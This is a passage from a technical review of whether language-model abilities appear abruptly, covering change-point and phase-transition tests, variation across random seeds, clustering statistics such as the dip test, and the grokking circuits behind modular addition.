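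In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, PELT found no significant change, though the steepness climbed to about 291 and then fell almost to zero by step 4,000. Rahbar attributes the extreme values to fitting errors. Song and colleagues found their phase transition in this same model, between steps 256 and 512. The results are compatible because the two studies measured different quantities, and a change point in one quantity doesn't imply a change point in another from the same network.

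### Comparing outputs instead of scores

Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, did without a test score altogether. At each point in training, they compared the text a model generates just before it with the text it generates just after. Half the sample texts $x$ come from each side, and their measure of distance is

$$D = \mathbb{E}\big[\,2\,P(\text{true side} \mid x) - 1\,\big]$$

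where $P(\text{true side} \mid x)$ is the probability that an ideal judge would give to the side that $x$ really came from. If the two sides are indistinguishable, $D$ is 0, and if they never produce the same text, it is 1. A model that answers "yes" 90% of the time before a point and 10% of the time after it has a distance of 0.64. A peak in $D$ marks a candidate transition.

The method needs no answer key, and it can find a change in behaviour that leaves accuracy the same. It can also find changes that have nothing to do with ability. When Arnold and colleagues prompted Pythia models with a bare number and raised it by one each time, the output changed abruptly between 2020 and 2021, probably because Pythia encodes numbers just below 2021 as one token and those from 2021 as two.

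Arnold and colleagues then looked for transitions during Pythia's training, using checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. With seven very short prompts, such as "I" and "?", the distance between neighbouring checkpoints peaked near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. Each peak came from a single outlying checkpoint rather than a transition. The output changed severely and then returned almost to what it had been. They confirmed this by comparing the checkpoint before each outlier with the one after it. This simple check would also catch the outlier in the table of emergence scores.

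Averaging six checkpoints on each side of a point made the method less sensitive to outliers. It also spread each comparison over about 12,000 steps, which made it hard to tell when a change happened or how long it took.

Arnold and colleagues treat every local maximum as a candidate, so the method has no null model for gradual drift. Their error bars cover the randomness of the generated text and the differences between prompts, but not ordinary fluctuation during training. If the output drifts slowly at a constant rate, the distance between neighbouring checkpoints grows roughly with the square of the gap, so applying the method to Pythia's early checkpoints would produce large differences from the checkpoint schedule alone.

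A precise null model doesn't help much if it describes the wrong thing. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a 3.6-million-parameter network on Shakespeare, one character at a time, and looked for a transition without using a logarithmic axis. They split the generated text into 21-word windows and counted the real and misspelt words in each. They reasoned that if words occurred at random, the counts would follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. During training, the ratio of variance to mean fell from about 1 to below 1 for real words and rose towards 1 for misspelt words. They interpret this reversal, along with a jump in average word length, as signs of a phase transition.

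The reversal doesn't require a transition. Suppose each word is real with probability $q$, independently of the others. The number of real words in a 21-word window then has mean $21q$ and variance $21q(1-q)$, so the ratio of variance to mean is $1-q$. For misspelt words it is $q$. As $q$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the first ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.9, however gradually the network improves. The Poisson model describes only how words are scattered through a text at one checkpoint, not the speed of change between checkpoints.

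### The physical test for a phase transition

Researchers often borrow the term "phase transition" from physics, where it means something stricter than a steep curve. In a finite system, even boiling happens slightly gradually. A true phase transition gets sharper as the system grows, following a definite rule, and would be infinitely sharp in an infinite system, whereas a smooth crossover stays gradual at every size. Physicists tell the two apart by comparing systems of different sizes, a method called finite-size scaling.

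Bi and colleagues applied this method to grokking on modular addition. They used the modulus $p$ as the system size and kept the network the same. For each $p$, they varied $f$, the fraction of the $p^2$ possible sums in the training set. They first ran 50 seeds for each combination of 13 prime values of $p$ from 53 to 251 and ten values of $f$, a total of 6,500 runs. They then did 3,300 more runs to examine values of $f$ between 0.36 and 0.46 more closely, with $p$ up to 397.

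At the end of each run, they measured $m$, the logarithm of the ratio of variation in the network's internal representations along the five main directions to variation along all the others. A high $m$ means the network has organised its representations around a few directions. As expected of a transition, $m$ rose more steeply with $f$ when $p$ was larger.

Steepening alone is weak evidence, so they next calculated a version of the Binder cumulant for each $p$ and $f$:

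$$U = 1 - \frac{\langle m^4 \rangle}{3\langle m^2 \rangle^2}$$

The angle brackets stand for averages over the 50 seeds. Multiplying $m$ by a constant doesn't change $U$, so the curves for different sizes can be compared directly. At a true transition, the curves should cross near the same value of $f$. They crossed near 0.39 in the first round and near 0.42 in the second, where the crossings were also closer together.

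The third test examined the variance of $m$ between seeds, which peaks near a transition. The peak should keep growing as a power of $p$ if the transition is real, but level off if it is a crossover. Bi and colleagues fitted both formulas and compared them by AIC, a measure of misfit that also penalises extra constants. The power law's AIC was lower by 11.4 in the first round and 16.8 in the second. By the usual conversion, the levelling-off formula was about 300 times less well supported in the first round and 4,400 times in the second.

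Those ratios make the evidence look stronger than it is. The second fit uses six values of $p$, and the largest $p in the study is only 7.5 times the smallest. The levelling-off formula is also easy to beat, since its curve can only bend downwards. A peak that grew faster and faster in this range and levelled off later would fit the power law better, but would still be a crossover. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a simple alternative, not every possible one. They also leave open whether the transition is abrupt, like boiling, or continuous. The Binder cumulant showed some sign of an abrupt transition for the two largest primes, but the seeds did not form the two clusters expected if two states coexist.

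Even if the conclusion is right, it concerns the amount of training data, not training time. The network's final state changes sharply as $f$ passes a critical value, but each run could still have reached that state gradually. The test also took thousands of runs, and no analysis of a single curve can replace it. Bi and colleagues describe fitting an S-curve to one run as "necessary but far from sufficient" for claiming a transition.

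### A score that fell to zero and came back

The most careful attempt to rule out noise in single runs of large models is in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*. Its clearest case comes from OLMo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The prompt contains 32 solved sums whose answers count up from 1 to 32. The next sum might be 68 − 62. The model can subtract and answer 6, or it can continue the count and answer 33. After 2.17 trillion tokens of training, the model got 81% of such questions right. At 2.19 trillion it got 0%, and at 2.21 trillion it got 81.7%.

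The test has 494 questions, so the standard error at 81% is 1.8 points. The fall is about 46 times as large, too large to be a chance result found by searching through many checkpoints. An unlucky prompt can't explain it either, because the researchers drew new solved sums four times at each checkpoint and averaged the results. An average of zero means that all four draws scored zero.

They then considered whether a damaged checkpoint or unreliable testing software had caused the swings. Either should have made scores on the ten common datasets swing too, but those scores stayed stable. This is a close comparison for sentiment and topic classification, since the unstable tests used the same kind of task with the labels reversed. It is looser for the sums, where a closer control would present the same 32 sums in shuffled order, so that their answers no longer counted upwards.

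To check whether pass/fail scoring caused the swings, the researchers plotted the probability of the correct answer minus the probability of the tempting wrong one. The swings remained, which rules out a tiny shift across a threshold, but a moderate shift could still look dramatic. If the two answers share all the probability, a fall in the logit margin from 2 to −2 moves the difference in probability from 0.76 to −0.76. Every question in this test also has the same kind of tempting wrong answer, so one change in the balance between counting and subtracting could flip all the answers together. Plotting the margin itself would show how large that change was.

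The researchers next tested whether training had become unstable, with the weights bouncing from side to side at every step. They loaded a checkpoint and its optimiser state, trained it for one more step on random documents, and measured how much its answers changed. The change was negligible even with a very high learning rate. The model's behaviour is therefore stable from one step to the next, though this test would not detect a slower oscillation over hundreds of steps.

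Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints partly addresses that gap. If the weights were circling a good solution, their average should lie near it and perform well throughout. Averaging reduced the swings in performance but did not remove them.

These checks make a strong case that the network's behaviour really changed and changed back. They don't show how fast it changed, because the checkpoints are 20 billion tokens apart, or what kind of change it was. The researchers describe the model as switching between pattern-matching and a more general kind of reasoning, but the swings seem to be specific to particular tasks. If one switch controlled every task, a checkpoint that did badly on one test should do badly on similar ones. The correlation between scores on two sets of film reviews with reversed labels was only 0.43, and between film reviews and topic classification it was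 near zero. Scores on paraphrases of the same reviews did rise and fall together, so the swings don't depend on exact wording.

The swings may still matter outside these tests. The researchers gave the same further training in mathematics to one checkpoint that had done well on their tests and one that had done badly. The first then scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the second scored 29.8%. If they used GPQA's main set of 448 questions, that gap is only about twice its standard error.

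The researchers propose that the score swings because several circuits compete for the network's limited capacity, and the most recent training data determines which one wins. They tested this by continuing to train one checkpoint on three selections of data. The score on the counting test kept swinging with randomly chosen data, stayed high with data from stretches of the original run that had favoured subtraction, and stayed low with data from stretches that had favoured counting. This is promising, but it is a small experiment on one model and one test, and the researchers call it preliminary. It doesn't identify what in the data matters, and nobody has located the competing circuits.

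If the data caused the failure, a second run that started from different random weights but read the same text in the same order should also fail near 2.19 trillion tokens. If chance in the starting weights caused it, the second run might fail somewhere else or not at all. The standard errors, repeated prompts and averaged checkpoints all come from a single run, so they show that its score changed by far more than measurement noise, but not how often another run would do the same.

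## Repeating the training run with different random seeds

A single training run is a random sample from the runs that the same settings could have produced, so its curve can't show whether a jump would happen in nearly every run or only in a few. To find out, researchers repeat the training with different seeds.

### What a seed controls

A seed can fix both the initial weights and the order of the training text, and experiments differ in which of these they vary. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter language models that read the same text in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) varied both the initial weights and the data order for the small Pythia models.

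These choices interact. *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports that, for an image-generating model, changing only the random noise added at each training step reproduced about 77% of the usual standard deviation between seeds, and changing only the initial weights reproduced about 67%. Squaring these figures gives each effect's share of the variance. If the effects were independent, the shares could not total more than 1, but these two add up to slightly more (0.59 + 0.45 = 1.04) even before counting data order. Initial weights that do well with one data order can do badly with another, so the initial weights alone are a poor guide to how a run will turn out.

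Even a fixed seed doesn't fully determine the result. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer with 11,856 parameters on modular arithmetic and counted a run as having grokked if its test accuracy reached 70%. Changing the number of processor threads changes the order in which a computer adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors. This alone changed whether the model grokked in 49 of 300 pairs of runs with the same seed, though the overall rate of grokking did not detectably change.

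Using the same seed for every model size doesn't make the runs comparable either. Zhao and colleagues point out that networks of different sizes have different numbers of weights, so the initial weights that one seed produces for them aren't meaningfully related.

### How better odds can look like a new ability

Suppose that every run either succeeds and scores 90% or fails and scores 0%, and that larger models differ from smaller ones only in being more likely to succeed.

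| Share of runs that succeed | Mean score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 0% |
| 30% | 27% | 0% |
| 60% | 54% | 90% |
| 90% | 81% | 90% |

When the share of successful runs rises from 30% for the smaller model to 60% for the larger one, the mean score rises from 27% to 54%, but the median score jumps from 0% to 90%. Three in ten of the smaller models also had the ability, so it was not out of reach at the smaller size.

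A developer who trains one model at each of these two sizes has a 42% chance (0.7 × 0.6) of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed, which looks like a full jump. The chance of the reverse, where the larger model seems to have lost the ability, is 12%. In the remaining 46% of cases, both models get the same score and the plot is flat.

The mean is misleading too, because no run scores anywhere near 27% or 54%. Adding the standard deviation as an error bar doesn't help. At a success rate of 30% it is 41 points, so the bar runs from −14% to 68% and gives no sign that the middle is empty. In general, if a share $q$ of runs succeed, with an average score of $s$, and the failed runs average $f$, then

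$$\text{mean} = q\,s + (1-q)\,f$$

The mean can therefore rise because more runs succeed or because the successful runs get better.

### Hundreds of runs on addition and counting

Zhao and colleagues looked for this pattern in transformers small enough to train hundreds of times. In the addition task, models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote the answer backwards and had hints that marked matching digits. In the counting task, models trained on listing up to 30 consecutive numbers and were tested on listing 60. The researchers varied model size by changing either the number of layers or the number of attention heads per layer, and at each size they trained 200 models on addition and 250 on counting.

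At many sizes, the runs' exact-match accuracies on addition formed a high cluster and a low one. The most common score jumped at a certain size, but the share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs both rose gradually, apart from one sharp step between two and three layers. With 200 runs, the standard error of that share is at most 3.5 percentage points, so chance can't account for much of this trend.

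To show what a single run per size might look like, the researchers picked two of the 250 counting seeds, the one with the highest emergence score and the one with the most nearly linear curve. The first curve jumps and the second climbs steadily, though the data and settings were the same. Because these two are the extremes of 250, they exaggerate the difference between ordinary curves, so the histograms of all the runs are better evidence.

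In counting models with four layers, the mean score fell and then rose again as the models became wider, but the average among runs that scored above 50% improved steadily with width. The mean dipped because medium-width models were less likely to learn the task. The means alone could not show whether these models learned the task less often or learned it less well.

### The smallest model that can succeed

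The size at which most runs succeed can be much larger than the size at which any do. In the addition experiments, highly successful runs first appeared at three layers, or at two heads per layer when the researchers varied the width, but success became the most common outcome only in larger models. One-layer models of every width failed to learn to count beyond their training lengths, though they were almost perfect within them. Zhao and colleagues call the size at which successful runs first appear the minimum capacity for the task, and argue that plotting only one run per size would often overestimate it.

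The distinction is useful, but the runs can't establish a "minimum capacity", because even if none of 200 runs succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as about 1.5%. Some abruptness with increasing depth is also unavoidable, because layers can only be added in whole numbers.

The success rate also depends on how long the models train. The addition models trained for 30,000 steps and the counting models for at most 10,000, so some of the failures might have succeeded later. In one of Ootani's experiments, all ten seeds grokked, but the jump came between about 320 and 760 passes through the training data. If training had stopped at 500 passes, some of those runs would have counted as failures. A success rate that rises with model size may therefore mean that larger models learn sooner, which Baherwani and colleagues found on average in Pythia.

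### Whether the scoring rule creates the clusters

Exact match could produce two clusters from runs that differ only slightly. To check this, Zhao and colleagues took the highest per-token loss in each answer and averaged it over the test:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \max_i \, \ell_i(x)$$

Here $X$ is the set of test answers and $\ell_i(x)$ is the loss on token $i$ of answer $x$, given the correct tokens before it. They chose the maximum because an average over tokens would hide rare mistakes. Suppose an answer has 40 tokens, with a loss of 0.01 on 39 of them and 5 on the other. The average is only 0.13, which looks like a nearly perfect answer, while the maximum is 5.

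The addition runs still formed two clusters under this score. The failed counting runs spread into a broad hump, so they were less clearly separated from the successful ones.

The researchers also plotted the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct token, and again found two clusters. This is weaker evidence because probability is a steep function of the margin. If the margins on the worst token were spread evenly from −6 to 6 across runs, 32% of runs would have a probability below 0.1 and another 32% would have one above 0.9. The histogram of probabilities would have two peaks even though the margins had none. The losses for the same runs would cluster near zero for the good runs but be evenly spread for the bad ones, so a separate peak at high loss is stronger evidence of two distinct groups.

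### The dip test

The usual statistical check for two clusters is Hartigan and Hartigan's dip test. For every score $x$, it takes the share of runs that scored $x$ or less, written $F_N(x)$. If the scores have a single peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and then flatter. If they form two clusters, it rises, levels off and rises again. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the observed curve and the closest single-peaked one. Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025), in *Z-Dip*, write it as

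$$\text{Dip} = \inf_{G \in \mathcal{U}} \, \sup_x \, |F_N(x) - G(x)|$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of all single-peaked curves. For two tight clusters, the dip is half the share of runs in the smaller one. It is 0.25 for an even split, 0.15 for a 30/70 split and 0.05 for a 10/90 split.

To judge whether a dip is large, the researcher draws many samples of the same size from a uniform distribution, which spreads scores evenly between two limits, and counts how many have a dip at least as large. The test is cautious because a uniform distribution is the single-peaked shape that is hardest to tell apart from two peaks.

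With few runs, the dip test often fails to detect separate clusters. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports ten runs on a difficult task, four scoring around 0.09 and six around 0.80. The dip test gave a p-value of 0.07, above the usual cutoff of 0.05, although a plot of the ten scores would clearly show two clusters. With very many runs, as Di Martino and colleagues explain, the test flags even tiny irregularities, so a low p-value doesn't show that the clusters are far apart.

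### Larger models with a reset top layer

Training a large language model 80 times from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues simulated it. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and trained the whole network further on a mixture of news text and practice questions for MMLU. They used 80 seeds per mixture, though an appendix gives 20 for one set of runs with the larger model.

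When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored near 0%. At a 10% share, one cluster of runs stayed near 0% and another scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. Above a 20% share, all 80 runs scored around or above 25%. At the 10% share, the loss on MMLU also formed separate clusters (dip test, p < 0.001). The distribution of the loss on the training text had a single smooth peak.

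A score near 0% is far below guessing, so the model isn't producing valid answers at all. The two clusters differ mainly in whether the model relearned the answer format. The experiment shows that chance can decide whether a model learns to answer multiple-choice questions, but it provides much less evidence about knowledge of the subjects.

The larger model avoided the low cluster at 10%, which the researchers attribute to its size. But it also trained for five passes through the data, while the smaller model trained for two, so size wasn't the only difference.

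Resetting the top of a network is an imperfect substitute for independent pre-training. All the runs inherit the same lower layers, so they could vary less than independent models would. They could also vary more, because the reset destroys the layer that turns internal activity into answer letters, and some runs may still be relearning it when the short training that follows ends. The results show that two outcomes are possible from one partly trained network, but they don't establish how likely each is for a Qwen model trained from the beginning.

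Madaan and colleagues trained ten models independently, but stopped too early to show whether the models' scores would diverge during a sudden jump. After 210 billion tokens, the models averaged 25.9% on MMLU in the lettered format, with a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, and none had clearly risen above chance. In a single run of a larger, 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy and the probability of the correct answer both jumped at around 800 billion tokens.

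### Runs that learn different rules

In their third main experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to turn English statements into questions. Changing "The dog can run" to "Can the dog run?" fits two rules, one that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and one that moves the main clause's auxiliary. Only the second rule works in general. It turns "The dog that can bark will run" into "Will the dog that can bark run?", while the first rule produces "Can the dog that bark will run?"

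All the practice questions fitted both rules. The training text also contained statements for the model to copy, and the researchers varied the share of these statements that had a structure favouring the correct rule. They then tested models trained with 80 seeds per setting on sentences where the two rules disagree.

With 90% of the copied statements favouring the correct rule, three-layer models formed one cluster at around 70% accuracy. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule just as systematically. The clusters also appeared in the loss and passed the dip test.

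This experiment is harder to explain by gradually changing odds. When the share of statements favouring the correct rule reached 10%, mean accuracy jumped from near 0% to 80%. No run can score above 100%, so if the failures scored close to zero, at least four fifths of the runs must have learned mostly the correct rule, which means the odds themselves changed sharply. Repeating runs doesn't always make a jump look gradual, though finer steps between 0% and 10% might reveal a gradual rise here.

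### Why average scores barely change between seeds

PolyPythias seems to contradict this. Van der Wal and colleagues found that average scores on common benchmarks were largely consistent across the ten seeds at each of the five small Pythia sizes. Only two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, stood out, and both had sudden spikes in training loss.

Their rule for spotting outliers could catch one stray run but could easily have missed a split into two clusters. It flagged a run if its score on a task was more than two standard deviations from the mean of the ten. If eight runs succeed equally well and two fail equally badly, the failures are only 1.9 standard deviations below the mean. If five fail, they are 0.95 below. But the plotted ranges across seeds would have shown a large, even split, so the stability of the averages is probably real.

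The averages can be stable even if chance decides every individual skill. Suppose a test covers $K$ equally important skills, and each run learns each skill with probability $q$, independently of the others. The standard deviation of the total score between runs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{K}}$$

If $q$ is 50%, the standard deviation of the score across seeds is 50 percentage points for one skill, 5 points for 100 skills and 1.6 points for 1,000. With 1,000 skills, almost every run would score between 47% and 53%, but any two runs would differ on about half the skills. The scores would form separate clusters only if most questions depended on the same skill, as MMLU questions depend on using the answer format.

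Individual answers in PolyPythias varied much more than the averages. The researchers measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for identical answers. By the end of training it was only about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, two runs would choose the same answer on 62.5% of questions. The disagreement doesn't prove that the runs had learned different skills, because runs that don't know an answer may guess differently. Baherwani and colleagues' repetition task is more direct evidence, since some of the same small Pythia runs learned it and others never did.

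Other repeated runs have been less stable than those in PolyPythias. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports the perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) of eight small language models trained with ordinary settings. Five ended between 19.0 and 19.7, and the other three at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among eight models with 1.3 billion parameters, even when the data order was fixed. Researchers therefore have to check whether average scores are stable for each training setup.

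### Runs can grow apart while all of them improve

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed the differences between Pythia runs through training. At each of 4,662 positions in a text, they compared two runs' predictions for the next token using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(p, p') = \sum_s p(s)\,\log\frac{p(s)}{p'(s)}$$

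Here $p(s)$ and $p'(s)$ are the probabilities that the two runs give to token $s$. The divergence is zero if the predictions are identical.

Until about step 16, the runs were similar because all of them gave every token roughly the same probability. From then until step 256, they became more alike as they learned how common each token is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they diverged sharply while learning to use context. After that they slowly became more alike again, and larger models did so faster. The smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started.

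The average loss fell throughout, even while the runs were diverging. Runs can give the correct token more probability while disagreeing more about the wrong ones. Suppose two runs first make identical predictions and give the correct token a probability of 0.01. Later, both give it 0.1, but one gives 0.5 to a wrong token A and 0.05 to a wrong token B, while the other does the reverse. Each run's loss has fallen from 4.6 to 2.3, but if they agree on all other tokens, the divergence between them has risen from 0 to 1.04.

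The runs converged most on common words and grammatical words such as "the", but on rare words they ended further apart than they began. An average over all tokens would hide this difference. It fits the idea that runs share the broad regularities of language and differ on details. But the measure averages the distance between pairs of runs, so it can't distinguish two tight clusters from one wide spread.

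Fehlauer and colleagues also used only seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Seed 3 is one of the two outliers in PolyPythias at 410 million parameters, and it is in four of the ten possible pairs of seeds. Typical runs of that size may therefore converge more than these five runs did.

### How many runs a claim needs

If an outcome occurs in a share $q$ of runs, the chance of missing it in $n$ runs is $(1-q)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the number of runs has to satisfy

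$$n \geq \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-q)}$$

| Share of runs with the outcome | Runs needed to see it at least once |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |

Three runs, a common number in published experiments, have a 34% chance of missing an outcome that occurs in 30% of runs. In Ootani's pilot on one arithmetic task, none of the three seeds grokked. When Ootani ran ten seeds with the same amount of data, three grokked.

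Estimating how often training succeeds takes more runs than showing that it can succeed. Three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate from 11% to 60%, and six in ten with a rate from 31% to 83%. Ten runs at each of two model sizes therefore can't reliably distinguish a 30% success rate from a 60% one. An 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 40 runs at each size.

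### Plotting and aligning the runs

The most informative plot has one dot per run at each model size. *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026) uses this format and also gives the mean for all runs and the mean for successful runs. The success rate should appear beside both means, because an average over only the successful runs hides the failures. Researchers should also choose the cutoff for success before they compare results. Zhao and colleagues used 20% accuracy for addition and 50% for counting. The exact cutoff makes little difference when the clusters of runs are far apart but could matter when they overlap.

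Averaging the training curves of runs that jump at different steps hides the jumps, just as averaging over skills does. Psychologists studying human learning have had the same problem. In *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, Smith and Ell (2015) simulated 50 learners who each went suddenly from guessing to near-perfect answers, but at different times. The average of their curves rose smoothly. Smith and Ell then aligned the curves at the point where each learner reached a set score, and the average showed the sudden rise.

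This alignment can also exaggerate a jump. By definition, the scores just before time zero haven't met the criterion and the scores just after it have, so random lows tend to fall before it and random highs after it. In simulations, Smith and Ell found that this effect was negligible for a rise from near chance to near perfection, but it matters for smaller rises. With neural networks, a researcher can reduce the problem by using half the test questions to find the time of the jump and plotting the score on the other half. This removes the luck of particular questions but not fluctuations in the weights, which affect both halves.

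Relative time is useful for comparing the order of events across runs, but it hides how long a change took. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) aligns runs by $(t-g)/g$, where $t$ is the epoch (the number of passes through the data) and $g$ is the epoch at which the run grokked. In its experiments, $g$ ranges from 29 to 3,000, so a rise that takes 300 epochs in the slowest run looks as steep as one that takes about three in the fastest. Claims about duration should use unscaled training steps. Runs that never jump have no time zero, so an aligned plot omits them and its caption should say how many there were.

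A sample of runs selected for a sharp rise can't show how often training produces one. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, restricted their main analysis to 70 runs with a clear plateau at chance followed by a relatively sharp rise. That selection suits their question, which is what happens during the plateau.

### When a large run cannot be repeated

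The fluctuation in scores between checkpoints near the end of a single run can substitute for repeated runs. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more over the last checkpoints also varied more between runs. This fluctuation accounted for 82% of the differences between benchmarks in how much scores varied with initial weights, and 86% of the differences in how much they varied with data order.

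Measuring how much a single run's score varies across its late checkpoints helps to judge whether a small gap between two models is noise, but it can't reveal a second cluster of scores from other seeds. A run that has failed at a task may stay near 0% at every late checkpoint, even if another seed would have scored 90%.

Some teams repeat only some of their training runs. *ReScraper* (2026) reports five seeds at its smallest model size, 400 million parameters. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three for the 3-billion-parameter setup that matters most to its conclusions, with average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. Repeated runs of a small model are weak evidence about jumps in a large one, because the success rate can change with size. Three runs of the 3-billion-parameter model are more relevant, but they can easily miss a less common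 outcome, and averaging over many tasks may hide one that does occur.

Another option is to restart training from a saved checkpoint several times, with the remaining text in a different order each time. Each branch requires computing only the rest of the run. If some branches acquire the ability and others don't, the outcome was not yet determined at that checkpoint. If all or none of them acquire it, the outcome may already have been determined, but independent runs could still differ, because the branches share all the training before the checkpoint.

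Lin and Wang used a related method on small networks. They restarted runs from many points on the plateau before grokking and briefly changed the weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training. Early on the plateau, the strength of the change had no orderly relation to when the network generalised. Later, more weight decay reliably brought the jump forward and less delayed it. These later changes had little effect on which solution the network reached, since moving the weights in a straight line from the original run's solution to the restarted run's hardly raised the test loss.

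A developer who can train only one model per size can still estimate how widely chance affects success by training more sizes. If chance matters over a wide range of sizes, the results should sometimes switch from success to failure and back as size increases. A single change from failure to success across many closely spaced sizes would suggest that the range is narrower.

### What separates the clusters

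Two clusters show that training led to distinct outcomes, but the scores don't identify the cause. In the grammar experiment, the researchers know that the clusters correspond to two rules because they built a test on which the rules give opposite answers. In the MMLU experiment, a score below chance suggests that the answer format is the cause. A low score on 40-digit addition is less informative, because the model might carry digits wrongly, lose its place in a long number or need more training.

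Clusters in the final scores also don't establish that any run learned suddenly. A successful run could have climbed steadily from 0% to 90% while the failed runs stayed flat, and the final histogram would look the same. Successful runs with similar scores may use different methods, since different seeds can produce different circuits for the same task. Repeated runs do let researchers compare the internals of two networks that have the same design and training text when only one has learned the ability.

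## Measuring internal structure during training

Scores measure only a network's output. To see whether the computation behind that output changed suddenly, researchers measure the network's weights and activations (the numbers its units produce for a given input) at each checkpoint, then compare how these measurements and the score change during training. This is easiest when researchers already know how the trained network computes its answers, as they do for a small transformer that learns modular addition.

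### Adding numbers on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs as training data. The network soon got every training question right, but its test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it climbed to nearly 100%. Each epoch was a single update on the whole training set.

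The network had learned to treat addition as rotation. On a clock with 113 positions, you can add $a$ and $b$ by turning the hand through $a$ positions and then $b$ more, and it ends up in the right place even if it passes zero. The trained network used five such clocks running at different speeds. On a clock of speed $k$, adding 1 turns the hand by the angle

$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

The five speeds, which Nanda and colleagues call key frequencies, were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The calculation has three steps:

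1. The embedding, which turns each input number into a list of activations, represents $a$ by $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, and $b$ in the same way.
2. The attention heads and the layer of units after them multiply these values to find where the hand points after both turns. The cosine of the combined angle, for example, is the product of the two cosines minus the product of the two sines.
3. The output layer gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ and adds up the scores for the five frequencies.

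The cosine is 1 when $c$ is the right answer. A single frequency would barely distinguish the right answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 shifts the angle by 112 of the 113 steps in a full circle, so it scores 0.998. With five frequencies of equal strength, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores about 2.6.

This formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Deleting any key frequency from the output raised the loss a lot, and keeping only the key frequencies cut the already tiny loss by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues removed the directions that carry the five frequencies from the network's hidden units, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

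### Two losses and three phases

Knowing the five frequencies allowed Nanda and colleagues to measure how much of the output depended on them at earlier checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they wrote the output scores as a sum of waves in $a$ and $b$, which is possible for any table of scores. They then calculated two progress measures.

The restricted loss is the loss after keeping only the constant term and the waves that represent $a+b$ at the key frequencies. It falls as the circuit becomes able to solve the problem alone. The excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after deleting only the key frequencies. It stays low while memorised answers are enough, and rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit.

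| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The circuit formed over 8,000 epochs, while the training and test losses changed little. Accuracy jumped later, during cleanup, when weight decay removed the memorised answers.

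A working circuit can have little effect on accuracy when the memorising part of the network adds enough noise to the scores. Suppose the circuit scores the right answer 5 points above every wrong one, and the memorising part adds random points with a standard deviation of 5 to each of the 113 answers. The highest-scoring wrong answer then gains about 12.5 points, and the network gets only about 8% of test questions right. If the standard deviation shrinks to 1, that gain falls to about 2.5 points and accuracy rises to about 98%, with no change to the circuit.

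Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking is not a sudden shift. This is true of the circuit's formation, which took more than half of the 14,000 epochs and so doesn't count as an internal transition. It is less clearly true of the cleanup phase, which lasted 4,600 epochs but included faster changes around the time of the jump. The sum of squared weights fell sharply, and the weights quickly became concentrated on a few frequencies.

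The three phases also depend on the training setup. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, the networks did not grok. With enough training data, the gap between the two losses disappeared, and both eventually fell sharply together. A sharp drop in loss on modular addition therefore doesn't always mean that a network is clearing away memorised answers.

### What researchers have to know in advance

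Nanda and colleagues found the key frequencies by studying the finished network. Halfway through training, nobody would have known which frequencies to keep, and the researchers say their measures can't predict when the jump will come. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) instead measures the share of the variation in hidden activations that depends only on $a+b$. Calculating this requires knowing that the task is addition, but not which frequencies the network will use.

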